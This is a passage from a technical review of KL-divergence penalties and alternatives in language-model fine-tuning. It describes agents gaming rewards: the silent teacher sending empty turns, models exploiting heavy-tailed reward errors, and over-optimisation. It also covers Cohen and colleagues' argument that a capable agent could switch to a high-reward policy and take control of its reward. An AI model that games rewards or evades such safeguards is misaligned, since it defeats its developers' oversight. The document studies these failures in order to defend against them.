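|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.199 | 0.111 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.184 | 0.130 |

The semantic reward also made confidence better at separating right from wrong answers in all three models, while the stated-confidence reward made it worse. Yu and colleagues ran both methods themselves, but they calculated the semantic method's confidence from 16 sampled answers and the stated confidence from only one, which somewhat favours the semantic method. The correctness reward alone did little further harm to calibration, perhaps because these models had already been through post-training.

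They also measure confidence as exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the groups, rather than as the share of the largest group. A 70/30 split therefore counts as 54% confidence instead of 70%, so the errors in this table are not comparable with those of Nakkiran and colleagues.

Unlike the Brier score, the semantic bonus doesn't favour accurate probabilities. In the 70/30 example, if the model gives the likelier answer with probability q, the average bonus is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q = 1. Fully maximising the bonus would make the model completely confident but only 70% accurate. The measured improvement probably comes from questions where the model can predict that it is likely to be wrong and learns to vary its answers.

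The bonus can reward wrong answers more than right ones. If all eight answers are different and one is right, the right one earns 1, while each wrong one earns 1.2 late in training. Training on the bonus alone reduced the Llama model's HotpotQA accuracy from 19% to about 3%. Training on both rewards raised it to 27%, compared with 31% for the correctness reward alone.

### The base model's probabilities or new ones

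Temperature adjustments are meant to reverse the sharpening that post-training causes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also mention a method by Luo and colleagues that uses the base model's calibration to correct the fine-tuned model and doesn't need known answers. Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuning method and the two confidence rewards instead use known answers to teach the model new probabilities.

Researchers can't tell from calibration error alone whether repairing a model's calibration has also restored the base model's distribution. Suppose a base model has 70% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. After training on similar questions, it might recognise 500 as easy, with 90% confidence and 90% accuracy, and 500 as hard, with 50% confidence and 50% accuracy. Both versions are perfectly calibrated. The new one is more useful to someone deciding which answers to trust, but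 it no longer has the base model's distribution. To detect the difference, researchers would have to compare the two models' probabilities question by question.

If the only goal is reliable confidence, the base model's probabilities are a sensible target for direct questions, where base models are well calibrated. They are a poor target for answers that follow step-by-step reasoning, where base models are underconfident.

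## Agents anchored to a predictive model: when closeness does not protect

Developers also keep a model near its base for safety. If people would never do something, a model trained to imitate people should rarely do it, and neither should a fine-tuned model that stays close to the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this protection fails for sufficiently capable agents. The paper considers an agent whose reward differs from what its designers want, so the behaviour with the highest reward may be harmful and the KL penalty has to prevent it.

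### Close to the model, far from the people

Training makes the base model p0 approximate the trusted people's distribution τ, which keeps KL(τ‖p0) small. The penalty keeps KL(π‖p0) small for the agent π. Neither limits KL(π‖τ), the agent's divergence from the people.

Cohen and colleagues show this with a coin example. Suppose people always choose heads, but a base model that has seen many of their choices still gives tails a probability of 0.5%. The people's divergence from the model is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it. But the agent chooses tails once in 200 times on average, and the people never do, so its divergence from the people is infinite. This can happen however small the first two divergences are, as long as the model gives tails some probability.

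A predictive model that mistakenly outputs tails once in 200 times may be tolerable, but an agent rewarded for tails can output it far more often. If the agent always chooses tails, its KL divergence from the model is ln 200 ≈ 5.3 nats, which is less than the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed.

### A one-off price for simple behaviour

The paper's main theorem is that even an ideal predictor leaves this kind of opening. The predictor is Solomonoff induction, which covers every program that could be generating people's actions. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^−n, and Bayes' rule then shifts weight toward the programs that predict the actions well. The predictor's output, ξ, is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

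Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the agent being about to send its first email to the White House. Let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and let U be the agent's utility function, for example its total reward. When E first happens, then for any v below the highest utility the agent could expect, there is a policy π that expects more than v and satisfies

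KL(π‖ξ) < Δ ln 2, where Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d

Here u is a number that tells a search program when it has found a good enough policy, and d is a small constant for the code of the search itself. The divergence covers all the agent's later actions, whatever it observes. (The published statement divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound than the proof does.)

The proof modifies each program that might describe people so that, once E has happened, the program searches for a policy whose expected value exceeds v and follows it. This adds at most Δ bits, so the modified program starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. Since E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions, and past data can't change their relative weight. When E happens, the modified programs together therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The predictor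 then gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π gives it, so the natural logarithm of the ratio of π's probability to the predictor's is at most Δ ln 2, however long the sequence is.

If Δ were 20 bits, the whole switch would add at most 13.9 nats of KL divergence. Most of this comes at the start, because after a few unusual actions the predictor assigns higher probability to similar ones. But the reward from the new policy can keep accumulating. Under a KL penalty of strength β, switching is worthwhile once the extra reward exceeds β·Δ ln 2, so a long enough run can justify almost any Δ.

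More data about people barely helps, because it makes the simplest unprecedented event still to come only slightly harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this event's complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, the agent's ten-billionth action is unprecedented when it arrives and takes only a few words to describe. Until then, the agent can imitate people without penalty.

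Nobody has calculated Δ for a real agent. A realistic goal and search procedure might take thousands of bits, which would put the bound in the thousands of nats. That is far more than developers usually allow for one response, but a limit of 0.001 nats per token allows 1,000 nats over a million tokens. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

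The theorem also guarantees high utility but does not show that such a policy is dangerous. That conclusion depends on a separate argument that a very capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of how it is rewarded.

### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by having an agent play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral 8x7B, a language model without post-training, generated the student's lines and served as the agent's base model. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

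The agent was a single trained layer that read Mixtral's internal activations and adjusted its next-token probabilities. The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty, but the agent either found a high-reward strategy and then stopped responding to the penalty, or never learned anything. They then built a hard limit into the agent, which capped its total KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation but let it distribute that total in any way.

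The agent learned to send empty messages, and the student tended to send empty replies, which the classifier gave a neutral score of 0.5. Because empty turns use few tokens, the agent could fit many of them into a conversation. For example, one friendly exchange of 50 tokens earns at most 1, while five silent exchanges of 10 tokens each earn 2.5. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to make room for more turns. A limit of 10 nats was too tight for that change, and the agent was only moderately successful at keeping the student silent.

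The agents used most of their budget on the first few silent turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, the share of empty turns stayed about the same with the 10-nat budget and rose with the 20-nat budget. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original model's teacher to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89%.

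If an agent always shows some behaviour and stays within 10 nats of the base model, the base model must give that behaviour a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly answer remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one of every 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent was farther from the training data than from the model. But they didn't count such conversations, and text from the web may well include worksheets and templates with blank lines after each speaker's name, which would look like silent replies.

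The result supports the claim that an agent can follow a simple pattern while diverging little from the predictor. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general because, as the paper acknowledges, silence is easy to describe whatever the reward.

### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists near the predictor, but it doesn't show that training would reach it. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces behaviour that the model already samples. If Δ is 100 bits, the guaranteed probability of the behaviour is only about 1 in 10^30, so the model might never sample it during training. The silent teacher was probably much easier to find, because each empty turn brought some reward and made the next one more likely.

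Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that plan, which could find a rare policy without having to come across it by chance. They also say that both Mixtral and their training method were too weak to show the full predicted failure. The theorem is best read as a reason not to rely on a KL limit alone as optimisers improve, rather than as a prediction about any particular training run.

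Other measures of distance can be worse than KL. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The paper proves that if an agent maximises its utility within a limit on this distance from the base model, only optimal actions become more likely, even if the base model copies people perfectly. An action that people never take could then become common, whereas a finite KL divergence from the base model keeps any action with zero probability under that model at zero.

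### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the anchor to the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). This imitator uses several models of the person it imitates. It ranks them by their current weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

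Suppose two models remain. One assigns probability 0.7 to left and 0.3 to right, and the other assigns 0.6 to left and 0.4 to right. The imitator goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.1. In an unfamiliar situation, one model might assign probability 1 to left and the other probability 1 to right, in which case the imitator always asks for help.

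If the true model τ is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Writing ν for the imitator, this means

KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖τ)

A limit on the agent's divergence from this imitator therefore also limits its divergence from the person. In the coin example, the imitator gives tails zero probability, so an agent with any finite budget never chooses tails. The probability that the true model always stays among those kept is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight.

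The drawback is the human time needed to answer the imitator's requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that these requests become rarer, in the sense that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite expected sum. They tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, using about half a million possible models and α = 10^−14. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left. The theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10^50, which is too large to indicate how much help a real system would need.

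The guarantee requires the imitator's list to include the true model, which is unrealistic when the model is of a person. Choosing α also requires a guess at the true model's initial weight. Nobody knows how to build a good approximation for a large language model. Training several models and using the lowest probability any of them assigns might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

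Keeping an agent close to human behaviour also limits what it can achieve. A commenter on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do a task they couldn't do themselves. Another reply gave the example of curing malaria, which people could recognise and reward even if they would never take some of the steps themselves. The paper accepts part of this objection, saying that its approach might give decent superhuman performance but not the best possible.

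*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes another way to make an agent cautious in new situations. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large negative reward possible. After a long run of high rewards, it has much to lose, so it avoids novel schemes.

### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

A KL limit can also fail when the base model is perfectly trustworthy, if the reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of an output's true quality and an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good when people aim for it.

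Suppose the base model produces a worthless output with probability 10^−12, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a million points, while typical outputs get about zero. A fine-tuned model that produces it once in 1,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the base model, has a divergence of

0.001 ln(0.001/10^−12) + 0.999 ln 0.999 = 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

The agent's average reward rises by 1,000, while its KL divergence from the predictive model barely increases. The user gains nothing from this. The quality of the outputs hardly changes, because 999 in 1,000 are the same as before.

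Whether this is possible depends on how quickly high rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a reward above r falls more slowly than e^(−tr) for every positive t, and light-tailed otherwise. The table compares outputs whose base probability is 1/r², a heavy tail, with outputs whose base probability is e^(−r), a light one. In every row, the fine-tuned model produces the output just often enough to gain 1,000 points on average.

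| Reward r of the output | How often the model produces it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1.5 nats | 1,000 nats |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 1,000 nats |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 0.0002 nats | 1,000 nats |

With the heavy tail, exploiting more extreme mistakes takes less divergence from the base model for the same gain in average reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. With the light tail, a reward of a million has a base probability of e^(−1,000,000), so producing it even once in 1,000 times requires a very large divergence. They also prove that, with any light tail, a limit on KL limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the limit does.

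A KL penalty may protect even less than a KL limit here. At β = 1, the model that maximises the KL-penalised objective makes the million-point mistake almost every time, because doing so gains a million points and adds only 27.6 nats of KL divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the model could still make the mistake in about 39% of outputs.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, optimisation improves true quality. The tilted target multiplies each output's base probability by exp(reward/β), which is exp(quality/β) times exp(error/β), so quality and error shift separately. If both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of each rises by 1/β. Half of the gain in reward is then a gain in true quality, which keeps growing as β falls. Heavy and light tails lead to the same difference in outcomes when a developer conditions on a high reward instead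 of using a penalty.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for ordinary text from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

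This is reassuring about those two models, but light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors, and real errors are probably not independent of quality. The theorem on heavy tails, like that of Cohen and colleagues, also shows only that bad policies exist. Whether a training run reaches one depends on how the training proceeds.

### Measuring over-optimisation

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a milder failure, now called over-optimisation. They used one fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained other models to predict its preferences. As they optimised against these proxies, the fixed model's score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalled or fell.

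Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. They assume that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any positive t, a policy with divergence K can then gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t turns this into σ√(2K), which explains the square root. The data sets a second limit, because nobody can reliably pick out the best responses without information about them:

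gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons people have made, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A budget K much larger than ln(pM) can't raise the ceiling on the gain further and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Even if p were 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the useful budget only from about 7 to 13 nats, and the ceiling by 37%.

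The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest achievable true reward grew almost exactly with √(ln M). A simple logarithm fitted the smallest proxy's results nearly as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

Aouad and colleagues drew up to 8,192 samples per prompt from a fixed model and chose among or reweighted them, instead of training a new model. Their method therefore can't reach outputs that the original model almost never produces, where the failures Cohen and Kwa describe would occur.

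Over-optimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar decline in DPO and related methods at higher KL budgets. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model was trained on a reward for surface features, including citations and legal language. Training raised that reward from −0.5 to 1.7, but the model's true reward stayed near zero throughout.

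### Tighter budgets and better rewards

When the reward is light-tailed, a smaller KL budget reliably reduces exploitation, but it also reduces useful improvement. At 0.1 nats, the σ√(2K) formula limits the gain to 0.45 standard deviations. When the reward is heavy-tailed, even this budget gives weak protection, because the model could still make the million-point mistake once in about 210 outputs.

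Bounding the reward removes the problem of enormous errors. If every score lies between 0 and 1, a mistake produced 0.1% of the time can raise the average reward by at most 0.001. The bound has to apply to each output's score. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a bounded function to the *average* reward makes matters worse, because once the average is high, the model gains most by moving back toward the base model and keeping only a few extreme outputs. A bound also doesn't stop a model from exploiting ordinary errors, as the silent teacher did with a reward that never exceeded 1 per reply.

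Having people keep judging the fine-tuned model's new outputs addresses these errors more directly, because the reward model can then learn from outputs that the original data didn't cover. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) reports that this reduces over-optimisation but is often too expensive.

### Penalising the ratio itself

KL averages the logarithm of π(x)/p0(x), so making a rare output a billion times as likely adds only 20.7 to the quantity being averaged. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

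χ²(π‖p0) = Σ π(x) [π(x)/p0(x) − 1]

Raising the probability of the worthless million-point output from 10^−12 to 0.001 gives a KL divergence of 0.02 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. With a chi-squared penalty and β = 1, the best policy produces that output about once in two million samples.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove what this penalty guarantees. Let c be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward under the base model, and measure both improvements in standard deviations. Then

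true improvement ≥ [proxy improvement − √((1 − c²)·χ²)] / c

Suppose c is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward rises by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 16, the lower bound is −0.5, so the true reward might have fallen. The lower bound is zero for the base model, so a policy that maximises it can't be worse than the base model. The policy isn't guaranteed to be better, though, and the developer has to know c to calculate the bound.

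For agents that act over many steps, the theorem compares both how often two policies reach each situation and what they choose there. A policy that gives a simulated diabetes patient slightly too little insulin each time makes choices close to the base's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The table shows true rewards in four tests (higher is better), with the traffic and insulin figures in thousands.

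| Test | Base | No penalty | KL on choices | χ² on choices | KL on situations and choices | χ² on situations and choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chat replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

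Every penalty prevented the collapse seen without one. For insulin, penalising the situations the agent reached, rather than its actions, mattered far more than replacing KL with chi-squared. For chat replies, penalising situations is equivalent to penalising actions, and chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each method at its best penalty strength, which developers wouldn't know if they couldn't measure the true reward.

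Huang, Zhan and colleagues apply the same idea to DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces log(π/p0) in the DPO loss with π/p0 + log(π/p0), which combines the chi-squared and KL penalties. If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy can multiply an output's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with about exp(R/β) under the KL penalty alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

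In one of their examples, the base model chooses a decent action half the time and each of two rare actions with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. One rare action is excellent and the other is bad. There is about a 14% chance that the data contains neither, and the learned reward may then confuse the two. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, their formulas give the bad action a probability of 96% under a KL penalty and 0.5% under the combined penalty.

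Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose outputs the data covers well, and that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes bounded rewards and a model flexible enough to represent the optimum. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that Rényi penalties, a related family, prevent unlimited reward inflation under some heavy tails for which KL penalties fail.

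Chi-squared also penalises the one-off switch in Cohen and colleagues' theorem much more heavily than KL does. Switching to a behaviour with a base probability of 2^−20 gives a KL divergence of 13.9 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. However, chi-squared penalises useful rare behaviour just as heavily. Conditioning GPT-2 on the word "Vampire", which appears in about one sample in 10,000, gives a KL divergence of 9.2 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 9,999. A stronger penalty also doesn't correct the base model's errors. In the coin example, the agent that copies the base model has a chi-squared divergence of zero from the model and an infinite one from the people.
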